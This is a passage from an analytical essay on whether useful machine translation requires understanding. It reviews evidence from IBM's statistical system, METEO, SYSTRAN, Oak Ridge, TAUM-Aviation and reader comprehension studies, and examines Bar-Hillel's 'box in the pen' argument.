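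The strongest version of the argument is more open to objection. Some readers want a poem as a particular translator understood it, just as a concertgoer may want to hear a particular pianist's interpretation. A machine could produce the same words without giving them that. Other literary aims pose less of a problem. When the aim is to reproduce the sound of the words, as in Reiß and Vermeer's Genesis example, readers can judge from the texts alone whether a translation succeeds.

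Premise 1 also covers only a translation's value to its user. A novelist may suffer if a clumsy translation appears under her name, even if its readers are content. People who care about the craft of translation may regret its decline even if every customer is satisfied. The argument leaves out these reasons to value human translation, but they do not show that machine translation is useless to its readers.

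Responsibility for the text is a harder case. Suppose a court accepts a foreign birth certificate only with a translation that a qualified translator has signed. An unsigned translation with the same wording is useless there. This is consistent with premise 1, since the user cannot do what she needs to do. But it contradicts premise 2, because the two translations have the same wording, reader and stakes, and differ only in whether somebody takes responsibility for them.

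Premise 2 therefore needs the addition that what a user can do with a translation may also depend on who vouches for it. The machine still doesn't have to understand anything, because a translator can check its output and sign it, but the translator has to understand the text to do so responsibly. Taking responsibility for a translation also takes time, as many of the European Commission's translators found with Systran.

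### The method as evidence of reliability

A second objection to premise 2 is that knowing how a translation was produced helps readers judge how far to trust it. If a person and a program translate a Russian sentence into the same English sentence, their translations are equally accurate, but a reader who knows no Russian cannot check that accuracy. A nurse cannot responsibly use a correct dose in a translated leaflet unless she has good reason to believe it is correct. Knowing that a competent person understood the original would give her that reason.

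Wilks complained that IBM's statistical system "either translates or it does not and you cannot ask why". He thought this was the only argument against using its output as a first draft for translators. Some translators might want to know the reason for a choice, though he was unsure how much that mattered. Errors were also hard to fix. Developers of a rule-based system can correct a faulty rule, but the only remedy in the purely statistical approach was more data.

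Graeme Hirst and Ronald Kaplan both spoke for the empiricists at the disputation, but Hirst asked how anyone could assess whether such a complicated structure had succeeded if nobody could comprehend it. In Mitchell's transcript, Kaplan answers that researchers can compare the system's behavior with people's behavior.

In July 1992, the US military's research agency DARPA tested machine translation systems in a way that didn't require anyone to know how they worked (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993, *Evaluation of Machine Translation*). Professional translators put *Wall Street Journal* articles into French, Spanish and Japanese. Several very different systems, and some human translators, then translated them back into English. Twelve people who did not know the source languages read the results and answered multiple-choice questions about each article, which were the same for every version.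 Panels of professional translators separately graded how faithful the translations were.

Kaplan was right that people can measure reliability from the outside, but an average score may not tell a reader much about the text at hand. Wilks reported that in DARPA's tests, Candide's quality varied much more from text to text than SYSTRAN's, and that human translators varied least. Suppose a system's translations mislead readers for 1 percent of parliamentary speeches and 9 percent of business contracts. Testers who used equal numbers of both would report an average of 5 percent, and someone who relied on that figure when reading a contract would underestimate the risk by almost half.

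Here it would help to know how the system learned to translate. Candide learned mainly from parliamentary debates, which is also why IBM's 1990 tables translated "hear" as "bravo". Anyone who knew this would have been wary of using it on contracts. If testers had already tried it on many contracts, the reader could rely on their results and would learn little more from knowing how it was trained. That knowledge is therefore most useful for kinds of text that nobody has tested.

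A translator's understanding also doesn't guarantee an accurate translation. Mitchell looked up one of IBM's example passages in the printed Hansard and found that "Starred question No. 63" had become number 43 in French. The people who produced the French text presumably understood what a parliamentary question was, but they still made a mistake that proofreading would have caught.

So premise 2 is true of whether a translation is accurate enough, but it needs qualifying when applied to whether a reader is entitled to rely on it. A good test record can justify that reliance even if the machine doesn't understand the text. Without a record, the reader has to consider how the system works.

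### Borrowed understanding

Critics have also argued that these systems only seem to work without understanding, because they depend on the understanding of the linguists who improve them, the translators whose work they learn from, and the readers who make sense of the output.

Wilks took his version of the charge from a folktale in which a traveler claims to be able to make soup from a stone, then gets his hosts to add one good ingredient after another. Wilks argued that IBM's statistics, stalled at around 40 percent, were the stone, and that "all flavor and progress" now came from the linguistics that IBM was adding.

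IBM's own figures allow a closer look. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *Analysis, Statistical Transfer, and Synthesis in Machine Translation*, compared two versions of their system. Both had learned from the same pairs of Hansard sentences. The plain version split the text into words and left the rest to statistics. The enhanced version took four further steps before it translated:

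- It labeled each word with its part of speech, using a program that had learned from words labeled by hand.
- It rearranged sentences to make French and English more alike. "Has the grocery store any eggs?" became "The grocery store has any eggs", with a marker for the question, and the French "ne" and "pas" became one unit.
- It reduced words to their basic forms. The plain version treated "parle" (speaks) and "parlé" (spoken) as unrelated words and had to learn each separately.
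- It gave common words numbered senses, so that "prendre" had one number for taking a car and another for making a decision.

The researchers tested both versions on 100 random sentences from Hansard, none longer than ten words. They judged 39 of the plain version's translations acceptable, compared with 60 of the enhanced version's.

That large improvement supports Wilks's claim that the statistics of the time were not enough. It does not show that linguistics accounted for all of the system's success, since the plain version already reached 39. Brown and colleagues gave much of the credit to the statistical part, because many of the new steps worked badly. The rule for English questions, for instance, succeeded only about 40 percent of the time. They could not say which steps had helped most, because they would have had to retrain the system for every combination. The numbered senses also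 came from statistics, not from a linguist's dictionary.

Wilks's second piece of evidence was the comparison with SYSTRAN. According to him, Candide did well in DARPA's tests but significantly worse than SYSTRAN on French texts that neither had trained on, even though French–English was not one of SYSTRAN's best pairs. IBM had taken about four years to reach this level, and SYSTRAN had taken three or four. IBM could reply that its method would be much faster for the next language. By 1996 Wilks was crediting SYSTRAN's success to thirty years of coding by hand.

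Developers of rule-based systems also borrowed statistical methods. In Knoblock's debate, Eduard Hovy described how the developers of Pangloss, a system based on linguistic and other knowledge, adopted statistical techniques when its funders began to test it on ordinary newspaper text, because people could not write dictionary entries and grammar rules fast enough. He said that developers of statistical systems added linguistics to improve quality, while developers of rule-based systems added statistics to cover more words and constructions. Church, in the reply "Statistical MT ≠ stone soup", found the quarrel tiresome because both sides were still a long way from fully automatic high-quality translation.

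Wilks thought the only real issue was whether purely statistical methods had a natural ceiling. One reason to expect a ceiling was that IBM's model of each language covered only three words at a time. He remarked that generating whole novels would be trivial if chains of 75,000 words were possible. Today's language models can take that many words into account, using neural networks in place of tables of counts. They translate far better than Candide did, and they do it without IBM's hand-written rearrangements. The 40 percent was a limit on what IBM could do by counting short sequences with the computers of 1992, not on learning from text.

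The rest of the objection still applies to neural systems, because they also learn from what people have written and translated. Candide's final training used 2,205,733 sentence pairs, by Berger and colleagues' count, most of them from Hansard. A translator had read and understood the speech behind nearly every pair.

In one of IBM's favorite examples, the program had learned to connect "starred" with the French for "marked with an asterisk". At the disputation, Geoffrey Sampson mocked the idea that researchers should wait for a program to teach them, to their "great surprise", that the two go together. Mitchell adds that "starred questions" was a fixed term of parliamentary procedure, so the program had recovered a French equivalent that parliament and its translators had already chosen.

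This dependence also limits where the method works. Wilks pointed out that few languages had anything like Hansard, and that the economics of IBM's approach would look very different if someone had to produce such a collection by hand. IBM did not have to pay for the translations because Parliament had already done so for its own reasons.

Bar-Hillel had planned from the start for readers to supply some of the understanding. He wanted the machine to offer several translations for each word and an editor who knew only the target language to choose among them. A German sentence of 25 words, with two possible translations for each word, yields 2²⁵ English sentences, or about 34 million, but Bar-Hillel found by experiment that choosing was rather easy, provided the machine had already sorted out the grammar and word order. He thought one nearby word was usually enough to settle each choice. This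 arrangement would save the time of bilingual people, who were scarce.

Mitchell criticizes developers for later relying on readers' work while describing the result as automatic. She argues that they expected people to train themselves to use poor output. Her main example is Church and Hovy's email program for glossing French messages. In a later version of their paper, they suggested that the program could act as training wheels for somebody learning French, who might eventually become a professional translator. Mitchell observes that as users got better at filling the gaps, the reader and the program together would look more and more like a successful translation system. She also quotes a DARPA official, George Doddington, who wanted to test the algorithms without people because "putting a human in the loop tends to dull sensitivity" to them. In her view, comparing machines with other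 machines helped guarantee that the systems would count as successes.

Her documents are good evidence of what developers expected, but they are not observations of readers, so they cannot show how much of the systems' success came from readers' effort. Her account of the tests is also too sweeping. As White and colleagues describe it, DARPA's 1992 evaluation included human translations for comparison and had professional translators grade the output. She is more convincing about how testing changed, since the cheaper tests that followed replaced those professionals with people who knew only English. The 1992 evaluation also supports her broader point that people contributed a great deal. Translations produced with human help scored higher than fully automatic ones on every measure of quality. With such help, Candide took about 69 percent as long as a human translator working alone.

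The usual reply is that every tool relies on its maker and its user. A bilingual dictionary contains the work of people who knew both languages, and it is no help to somebody who cannot read, but it is still useful without understanding French. Human translators also use dictionaries and rely on their readers to know something about the subject. Premise 2 explicitly includes the user's knowledge, so the readers' contribution is not an objection to the argument.

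The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that borrowed understanding makes a translation useless, but it does not justify the larger claim that useful translation needs no understanding anywhere. These systems show that the machine between the writer and the reader can do without understanding, while people supply it at other points. This also weakens Mercer's boast about doing without linguists, since a system that learns from two million human translations still depends on people who understand language.

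The charge also matters for anyone deciding whether to use machine translation, because a system that serves one reader well may fail another who knows less about the subject. A patient with a badly translated leaflet, for example, usually doesn't know enough pharmacology to make up for the translation's errors.

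## What people have gained from translation without understanding

The argument's third premise is that systems without understanding often produce adequate output. The longest record relevant to this premise comes from Canadian weather forecasts. METEO, a rule-based system from the University of Montreal, began translating the forecasts from English into French in May 1977, and its successors were still in use in the 2000s.

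### Weather forecasts

The idea came from a translator in the government's weather section, who thought such repetitive texts might suit a machine. Few translators had stayed in that section for more than six months, according to Thouin (1982) in *The METEO System*.

Forecasts form what linguists call a sublanguage, a part of a language with its own vocabulary and usage. Lehrberger (1982) thought automatic translation was feasible within sublanguages, and forecasts show why. In general English, "light" can refer to lamps, colors or suitcases, but in a forecast it describes wind, rain or snow, so a program that translates only forecasts needs only that meaning. Langlais, Leplus and colleagues (2005) found only about 10,000 different words in some 4 million pairs of forecast sentences. The sentences are also uniform, mostly giving a weather condition or a change from one condition to another,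 as in "rain changing to snow". By limiting METEO to forecasts, its developers had already made most of the choices that a translator would use knowledge of the subject to make.

METEO used bulletins' codes to identify the ones it could handle. It expanded abbreviations, translated place names and fixed phrases, converted times to the 24-hour clock, looked up the remaining words and tried to fit each sentence to a known pattern. If a word was missing from the dictionary, or a sentence was ambiguous or fell outside the grammar, METEO sent the whole sentence to a translator's screen, and the translator supplied the French.

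The program ran on the same computer that calculated the forecasts from a mathematical model of the atmosphere, but it did not use the model. It took about fifteen minutes of the computer's time a day.

Thouin reports that the weather section had 18,000 words to translate every day and submitted about 11,000 of them to METEO, which translated about 80 percent of those without help, or about half of the section's total. The 80 percent figure does not directly measure accuracy. Translators examined printouts of METEO's work during the first three years and reported weaknesses, but Thouin still wanted them to be able to reread and correct the sentences that METEO had "successfully" translated.

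Church and Hovy cite Pierre Isabelle, a member of the Montreal group, for the later figure of 97 percent. METEO was by then translating 20 million words a year. Church and Hovy attribute most of the improvement to better telecommunications, since garbled transmissions had caused many of the failures. Other rejected sentences contained spelling mistakes or broke the weather service's own format rules. So the rise from 80 to 97 percent mostly reflects cleaner input, not a large gain in the quality of the French.

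Kittredge (1981) reported that METEO's output normally needed no revision. That had changed by the time Chandioux and Grimaila wrote *"Specialized" Machine Translation* (1996), which mentions government employees who post-edited the output.

Machine translation let the government extend its French forecasts to the whole country without hiring more translators, at a computing cost of three or four Canadian cents a word. All but one of the section's translators had by then stayed for at least two or three years. They no longer had to translate the most monotonous sentences, and they did not have to correct machine translations of the difficult ones.

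The same narrowness made METEO hard to use elsewhere. When the US National Weather Service needed French forecasts for the 1996 Olympic Games in Atlanta, Chandioux and Grimaila, whose company maintained METEO, had to build a new version, METEO 96, because American forecasters wrote differently. They updated its rules and dictionary nine times during the Games as new wordings turned up, including "tommorrow", which one forecaster had started to write. The system processed 306,000 words in 1,708 reports, and three bilingual meteorologists post-edited the output. The developers call the translations "near perfect (93.2%)" without explaining what they counted. They estimate that the two meteorologists on duty each day produced as much as nine professional translators.

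Canadian weather translation has since moved from rules to examples. *The Long-Term Forecast for Weather Bulletin Translation* describes an experimental replacement that combined an archive of past sentences with a statistical system and used a small neural network to rank the candidate translations. The paper reports results comparable to METEO's. The tool in the Meteorological Service of Canada's *Request for Information 5000077998* produces a first draft using only bulletins and alerts that the translation team has already translated. The team translated about 2.15 million words in fiscal year 2022–23 and had to return nine out of ten of the most urgent jobs within two minutes. According to Blacklock's Reporter's *It's Weathermen v. Machines*, the weather service has been looking for AI software to replace the team altogether.

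### Scientists who read raw output

The Georgetown system, also rule-based, had to handle a much wider range of texts. The National Academies' *The Present State of Machine Translation*, a chapter of the 1966 ALPAC report, treats it as a failure. After eight years, the project had resorted to post-editing in 1962, and the edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary ones. Yet the scientists who asked its developers to keep "waterfalls" for "cascades" continued to read its raw output until 1973. They worked at Euratom's research center in Ispra, Italy, and at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

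In *Computerized Russian Translation at ORNL*, Jordan, Brown and Hutton (1977) describe the service they helped to run at Oak Ridge. Its dictionary held about 31,000 Russian stems, enough to recognize some 300,000 word forms. Many entries had instructions that depended on the neighboring words. For example, one common three-word Russian phrase translates word for word as "according to extreme measure". An instruction attached to the middle word checked the words on either side and replaced all three with "at least".

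The laboratory translated a paper only when somebody requested it, and billed that person. Specialists received unedited translations because they could correct the errors in their heads. More than 90 percent of survey respondents rated the translations in their own subject "good" or "acceptable". The fact that people paid for the translations is perhaps better evidence that they were useful, since nobody had to keep ordering them.

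In 1972 and 1973, Bozena Henisz-Dostert surveyed users at both centers. Church and Hovy quote her results:

- 96 percent had recommended machine translation to colleagues or would do so.
- The users judged 21 percent of the text unintelligible.
- They said it took almost twice as long to read as an original English text. Human translations took about a third longer.
- 87 percent preferred machine translation if a human translation would take three times as long to arrive.
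- More than 95 percent had no trouble getting used to the style.

These readers found a fifth of the text incomprehensible, but they put up with it because they got the paper sooner. Some also felt that "the machine is more honest", and a paper of marginal interest was easy to throw away when no translator had labored over it.

The survey's 96 percent figure probably overstates how satisfied an average scientist would have been, because scientists who had tried the service and given up on it were unlikely to be among its users in 1972. At least one respondent skewed the results in the other direction. He praised the system in conversation but marked it down on the questionnaire, explaining that the developers would stop improving it if he seemed satisfied.

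The 21 percent also covers only the passages that readers knew they had not understood. A comparison in the ALPAC report measured comprehension directly. People who read raw machine translations in physics were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower.

Both results can be true. The test compared a machine translation with a human one as if both were available immediately. A physicist at Oak Ridge had to choose between a poor translation now and a good one weeks later, and often wanted to know only whether the paper mattered. François Kertesz, who kept the Oak Ridge service going, wrote in 1964 that only the person who needs the information can judge whether getting it immediately is worth the awkward prose.

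### Fast translation at the European Commission

The European Commission began work on its rule-based system, SYSTRAN, in 1976. *Post-editing Systran* (Wagner, 1985) gives the rules of the Commission's rapid post-editing service. Translators were to correct only nonsense and errors, then ambiguous phrases if they had time left. They were to avoid long research and label the result as rapidly post-edited machine translation. Translators who worried about producing low-quality work were told not to do rapid post-editing.

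Evans (1986), a Commission translator who had worked for the British tax authority, had no trouble accepting half an hour a page and "too bad if any mistakes are left". But some colleagues had difficulties with this that Evans described as almost ethical.

The divisions had expected a good market for rough translations, because translators often hear that they are too perfectionist. Wagner calls the clientele they found enthusiastic but extremely small. Wagner suspected that this was because SYSTRAN translated only from English and French, which most Commission officials could already read. Many officials in Brussels didn't need a rough translation to read a French document, whereas a physicist at Oak Ridge did need one to read a Russian paper.

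Demand grew once officials could order raw output themselves. *The Use of Machine Translation in the Commission* (Senez, 1995) reports that SYSTRAN translated 4,000 pages for the Commission in 1988 and 140,000 in 1994. Senez, who worked in the translation service, attributes the growth to a promotion campaign and better email. The translations were free and arrived within minutes. About 2,500 people used the system, 80 percent of them from outside the translation service. Professional translators still produced over a million pages in 1994.

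A survey found that regular users made limited use of SYSTRAN to read documents in unfamiliar languages, the task for which raw output seems best suited, because it offered few of those languages as sources. Most users were administrators who had to produce short letters, minutes and memos in another language. Some wrote in their own language and had SYSTRAN translate into one they knew badly or not at all. Senez considered this potentially dangerous, and the system inserted a warning every 300 words or so that the text was raw machine translation. About 90 percent of users corrected the output or had a colleague correct it. Most of these corrected texts went to a wider audience, although the Commission had supposed that they stayed inside the institution.

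The Commission later set up a network of freelance post-editors for officials who had nobody to help them. Senez (1998) writes that the alternative was quite often no translation at all. The service was meant for short-lived documents, and professional translators remained responsible for anything legally binding or intended for publication. The Commission moved to a statistical system in 2013 and to a neural one, eTranslation, in 2017.

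### Where machine translation failed

In 1976, Canada's Translation Bureau asked the Montreal group to repeat its success, this time with aircraft maintenance manuals. The air force was to receive a new patrol plane in 1980, with documentation said to run to 90 million words, and officials feared that the plane would be obsolete before people had translated the documentation. The group built TAUM-Aviation, another rule-based system, and developed it on manuals for hydraulic equipment.

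Macklovitch (1984), in *Recent Canadian Experience in Machine Translation*, uses the instruction "Remove fitting and drain plug" to explain why manuals are harder than forecasts. It could mean that the mechanic should remove both a fitting and a drain plug, or remove the fitting and then drain the plug. "Remove fitting and drain tank" has the same form, but there "drain" may well be a verb. To get both right, the dictionary had to record that one drains a tank but not a plug.

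An independent evaluator tested the system in 1980 on 14,000 words. Revisers corrected its output and also corrected human translations of the same texts. The evaluator rated the raw output at about 80 percent of the level of unrevised human translation for intelligibility, fidelity and style, which was good for the time. Isabelle and Bourbeau (1985), in *TAUM-AVIATION*, give the costs per word in Canadian dollars:

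| Task | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the text | 0.014 | – |
| Translation | 0.079 | 0.100 |
| Revision | 0.068 | 0.030 |
| Typing and proofreading | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| Total | 0.183 | 0.145 |

TAUM-Aviation translated more cheaply than a person did, but it lost that advantage because revising its output cost more than twice as much as revising a human translation. Like METEO, it produced nothing when it could not fully analyze a sentence. This happened with about a third of the test material, and the reviser had to translate those sentences from scratch.

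The dictionary was a bigger problem than the difference of 3.8 cents, which did not end the project because the evaluator expected running costs to fall. He also noted that the system halved the human working time. But each dictionary entry needed so much information of the kind that "drain" required that one person could add no more than about 450 terms a year, at $49 each. The system would have had to translate five to six million words a year to pay for its staff of eight, and the Bureau did not have that much text on hydraulics. When the group tried the system on electronics manuals, the restrictions written for hydraulics did more harm than good. The Bureau gave up the plan in September 1981, after spending over $2.7 million on machine translation between 1976 and 1980.

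The second Canadian failure involved Weidner's MicroCat, a commercial system that was also rule-based. In 1985, six translators from three government departments used it for four and a half months. Macklovitch, who supported them on site, insists in *Evaluating Commercial MT Systems* (1991) that they had every advantage. They were eager to take part, the company trained them and helped choose simple, repetitive texts, and each translator worked on only one kind of text.

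After about ten weeks of the trial, four of the six translators were working faster than they did in their usual jobs, but they now also had a word processor, a quiet room and no meetings to attend. Macklovitch therefore had them translate 24 texts with the word processor alone, and they were nearly twice as fast as with the MicroCat. Even when he excluded the time the machine spent translating and part of the work on its dictionary, translating with the MicroCat was still 27 percent slower. Excluding the typing of the source text as well reduced the gap to 5 percent. These comparisons used only the four translators who got on best with the system.

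Post-editing took up over 45 percent of the time. Adding words to the dictionary helped less than the company had suggested, because at least half of the sampled corrections concerned problems that no dictionary entry could solve. When the consultant asked the translators whether they wanted to keep using the system, all six said no.

This trial is better evidence than most of the sellers' claims because it separated the effect of machine translation from that of the word processor. The texts were under 1,500 words, a length that Weidner's own representative had insisted on. This put machine translation at some disadvantage, because the time spent preparing such short texts counted heavily in the results.

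### Why readers were content and translators were not

Church and Hovy pointed out that a reader can skip errors that a post-editor must repair, and this explains much of the difference between the Oak Ridge users and the Weidner translators. The two groups also had different alternatives. Without the machine, the Oak Ridge scientists would have waited for a translation or gone without one. The Weidner translators could already read the source, so the machine could only help them by saving time, which it didn't do in the trial.

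Correcting the output was unpleasant as well as slow. Wagner remarks that SYSTRAN made errors "which no human, even a small child" would make, and translators who were used to choosing words freely had to work with the ones on the screen. But METEO's translators, who had helped to design it, were happy working with it. At the Commission, many translators who had rejected SYSTRAN for full-quality work accepted it for rapid post-editing, provided it was a real service to the reader.

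Macklovitch (1996), in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, concluded from cases like these that machine translation could compete with human translation if the subject was narrow enough for developers to build a special system for it, as with METEO, or if users would accept less than the best quality. Users might do so because they could get no other translation or because they wanted to save money on a text that few people would see. He thought both situations were relatively rare. In 1995 he knew of no estimate above 5 percent for machine translation's share of the world translation market, and even that seemed generous to him.

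The two conditions fit the older evidence well. TAUM-Aviation and Weidner met neither, because the subject matter was too broad and the Bureau wanted finished translations from both systems. But market share was a poor guide to the second condition, because it compares machine translation with work that people would otherwise have paid a translator to do, and many users would never have paid one.

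The internet made such users common. In 2025, Google said people were translating around a trillion words a month through its services, which now use neural translation. Human translators could not handle that much text, so for most of it the alternative must be no translation.

Neural systems now help professional translators too. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), the economist Ali Merali had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks, either unaided or with one of 13 language models. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, the translators worked about 12 percent faster and graders gave their translations higher marks. The less skilled translators gained most. A bureau that repeated the Weidner trial today would probably get the opposite result, even with varied subjects and demanding readers.

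### What readers can do with the output

Satisfied users may be mistaken about how much they have understood. Some researchers have therefore given people machine-translated texts and tested them.

The US military tests its linguists with the Defense Language Proficiency Test. Jones, Shen and colleagues (2005) had an Arabic version of the test translated into English by machine and by professional translators, and gave it to 69 English speakers. With the machine translations, readers reached about level 2 on the government's scale, which roughly means following factual texts on familiar subjects. They did not reach level 3, which requires following argument and implication. A second study, from 2007, used output from three research groups, at a time when most Arabic systems were statistical. Readers answered 74 percent of the questions correctly from machine translations and 95 percent from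 human ones, and they took 15 percent longer to read the machine translations.

For routine intelligence work, 74 percent may be enough to decide which documents a linguist should read, but it is too little for anyone who must act on the details.

Matsuzaki, Fujita and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Machine Translation Systems with Second Language Proficiency Tests*, tested 320 Japanese pupils aged 12 to 15. They took 40 short English dialogues from practice papers for university entrance. Each dialogue had one line missing, which the pupil chose from four options. For example, a traveler might ask about a reservation and the clerk might reply that he cannot find "that name", so the missing line must have contained a name. The pupils saw everything in Japanese and did not know who or what had translated it. Each pupil got twelve problems, three from each of four translation sources, and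 had one minute per problem.

| Translation | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Google Translate | 52.4% |
| Yahoo Translate | 69.6% |
| Person who saw the sentences in random order | 69.3% |
| Person who saw the whole dialogue | 87.5% |

Guessing would have given 25 percent. The machine translations dated from June 2014, before neural systems reached the public. Google's system was statistical, but Matsuzaki and colleagues do not say how Yahoo's worked.

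The translator in the third row understood English well, and each sentence made sense to him, but pupils did no better with his work than with Yahoo's. Once he could see the dialogues, pupils did far better with his translations. Much of the machines' shortfall may therefore have come from translating each sentence separately, as most systems then did. Language models can now take a whole document into account, which removes that handicap. The 2014 figures are therefore a poor guide to how pupils would do today, though the human result of 87.5 percent is still a standard to aim for.

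A dialogue test is also unusually sensitive to detail, because one wrong word can hide the clue. People's rankings of translation quality often didn't match the pupils' results. For any two translation methods, the rankings and the results favored the same version of a problem in fewer than 70 percent of cases.

Researchers can measure the benefits of translation by its effect on trade, without relying on opinions or exam questions. In 2014, eBay introduced its own statistical system to translate listings for buyers in Spanish-speaking Latin America. In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019) compared American sellers' exports to those countries with their exports to other countries, before and after the change. They estimate that the new system raised exports on eBay by 10.9 percent.

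The comparison with other countries makes it unlikely that general growth explains the increase. Exports also rose more for listings with longer titles and for products whose differences a buyer has to read about. A language barrier should matter most in these cases, so this pattern points to translation too. An extra sale does not prove that the listing was translated accurately, since the buyer may have relied partly on the photograph and the price. But buyers relied on the translated text enough to spend money they would otherwise have kept or spent elsewhere, even though the program that produced it did not understand the products.

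## The objection that translation requires knowledge of the world

The physicists at Oak Ridge and the buyers on eBay accepted translations that fell below professional standards, but the best-known objection to machine translation concerns output that meets those standards. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, argued that no program could match a qualified translator without human help, because translators use their knowledge of the world and machines have none.

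In Bar-Hillel's example, a boy called Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or a playpen, and anyone who knows English picks the playpen without thinking. French has a separate word for each, "stylo" and "parc", so a program that translates into French has to choose between them. Bar-Hillel noted that the program has to settle what the English means before it looks for a French word, so this is not strictly a problem of translation.

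His argument has four premises:

1. A qualified translator would translate "pen" correctly here.
2. The translator can do so only by knowing the relative sizes of toy boxes, writing pens and playpens.
3. A machine doesn't have this knowledge, and nobody can give it to one.
4. Sentences like this turn up in real texts, at least occasionally.

If all four are true, a person has to correct the machine's output before it can equal a translator's.

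Macklovitch, in his later assessment of the argument, adds that the translator must not only know the sizes but also reason that an object inside another is normally the smaller of the two. Bar-Hillel allowed that in a fairy tale or a dream the box might be inside a writing pen, so this reasoning makes the playpen reading almost certain but does not prove it.

Weaver suggested that enough neighboring words would determine the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel replied that this was true only for intelligent readers, the people for whom authors write. A program could process the whole paragraph about John, or a whole book, and still not find the sizes of pens and boxes stated.

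When Bar-Hillel presented the example to colleagues, they first asked why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need "a universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, and called the idea "utterly chimerical". In a sense, people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them. Bar-Hillel could imagine a machine that made such inferences too, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them in the same circumstances as a person.

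The example of the chairs shows that nobody could write down every fact, but it is a poor argument against machines, because a program that stores the number eight and a rule for comparing numbers can answer every one of those questions. Knowing which of the endless possible inferences to draw is much harder. The story about John doesn't mention size, so the reader has to think of it unprompted.

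Bar-Hillel also thought that early progress had misled people. Suppose a Russian sentence of twenty words has tens of thousands of possible English versions. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 3⁴ = 81 versions remain, and the work looks nearly finished. Bar-Hillel called this a case of the "80% fallacy", a term he took from other researchers. In his view, the last 20 percent would take many times the effort of the first 80, and a few percent would remain out of reach.

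Bar-Hillel was right to warn about the effort required, as the developers of TAUM-Aviation found when they had to extend its dictionary. But he offered little beyond the example of the pen to support his claim that a few percent would always remain out of reach.

### What Bar-Hillel ruled out and what he granted

Bar-Hillel published the demonstration as an appendix to a survey of the field, for which he had visited nearly all the major American research groups. In the survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he wrote that full automation was incompatible with high quality, so anyone who wanted a practical system had to give up one or the other.

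He did not object to giving up quality, and said there were "very many situations" in which people would be satisfied with less. He did not think scientists would be, but the scientists who read raw output at Oak Ridge and Ispra were satisfied with it.

Giving up full automation meant employing a post-editor. Bar-Hillel thought commercial translation centers that worked this way had a serious chance of being established, especially once machines could read print. Typing a Russian text into the computer cost perhaps half a cent a word, when human translation cost one to three cents.

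Bar-Hillel did not dispute that translation without understanding is useful for some purposes. His argument is against the strongest version of the claim, that it can serve every purpose as well as an expert translator. Whether the argument also counts against the middle version, that such translation is good enough for most practical purposes, depends on how often sentences like the one about the pen occur. Bar-Hillel said he had no idea, but he was ready to assume that they were rare in some scientific texts and that a whole article might contain none.

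Macklovitch distinguishes two readings of the argument. On the narrow reading, a single sentence of this kind is enough to rule out fully automatic high-quality translation, because someone then has to correct the output. Macklovitch calls this version logically impeccable and says it did not attack a straw man, since many research groups of the time were pursuing that goal.

Bar-Hillel's narrow argument is less secure than he suggests. He defined high quality as the standard of the average qualified translator, admitted that such translators make mistakes, and said that he was comparing averages. A program that misread one "pen" in every ten articles could still equal a translator who made some other mistake just as often. The argument therefore also depends on sentences with this kind of ambiguity being fairly common, and Bar-Hillel had no evidence that they were.

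On the broad reading, machines will never reach the standard. Bar-Hillel wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" could work out the meaning of "pen" in his story. Macklovitch also quotes a 1962 article in the *Times Literary Supplement*, where Bar-Hillel said that unaided machine translation would "never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. His example was "slow neutrons and protons". A translator may have to decide whether the protons are slow too. The grammar leaves this open, but a physicist usually knows.

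In 1995 Macklovitch thought the broad prediction had largely come true. By then everyone in the field accepted that a program needs some encyclopedic knowledge to translate unrestricted text correctly, but the programs that reasoned with such knowledge were all more or less toy systems.

### Translating "pen" by counting words

A statistical program like IBM's has no information about the sizes of things. Suppose its translation of "The box was in the" ends with "dans le", which fits both "parc" and "stylo". It multiplies two probabilities for each candidate, as it did for "bank". The numbers are again invented.

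| Candidate | P(pen given candidate) | P(candidate after "dans le") | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| parc (playpen) | 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0.00002 |
| stylo (writing pen) | 0.8 | 0.00001 | 0.000008 |

"Parc" usually means a park, so translators seldom translate it as "pen". But for the same reason, it follows "dans le" forty times as often as "stylo" does. The product of the two probabilities is two and a half times larger for "parc", so the program prints "dans le parc".

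That answer is right only by accident. For "The ink was in the pen", the two preceding French words and all four probabilities are the same, so the program again prints "parc", which means playpen and is wrong here.

A wider window corrects this mistake. Suppose the program also counts which words tend to occur in the same sentence, and that a word related to ink makes "stylo" ten times as probable. The product for "stylo" rises to 0.00008, four times that of "parc", so the program correctly chooses the word for a writing pen.

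Bar-Hillel also gave a counterexample to this method, the sentence "The inkstand was in the pen." An inkstand is too big to fit inside a writing pen, so "pen" must mean a playpen here. But "inkstand" is as closely associated with writing as "ink" is, so it gives "stylo" the same tenfold boost. The program therefore mistranslates a sentence it would have translated correctly with less context.

| Sentence | Right answer | Two words of context | Wider window |
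|---|---|---|---|
| The box was in the pen | parc | parc | parc |
| The ink was in the pen | stylo | parc | stylo |
| The inkstand was in the pen | parc | parc | stylo |

Bar-Hillel compared his sentence with "The pen was in the inkstand", which contains the same words but refers to a writing pen. A program that only checks which words occur together has to treat the two sentences alike.

### Minsky, Wilks and Spärck Jones

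According to Wilks (1979), in *Machine Translation and Artificial Intelligence*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, agreed that machine translation required human knowledge, written in a form that a program could use. Bar-Hillel thought this made high-quality machine translation impossible, but Minsky took it as a description of what researchers had to build.

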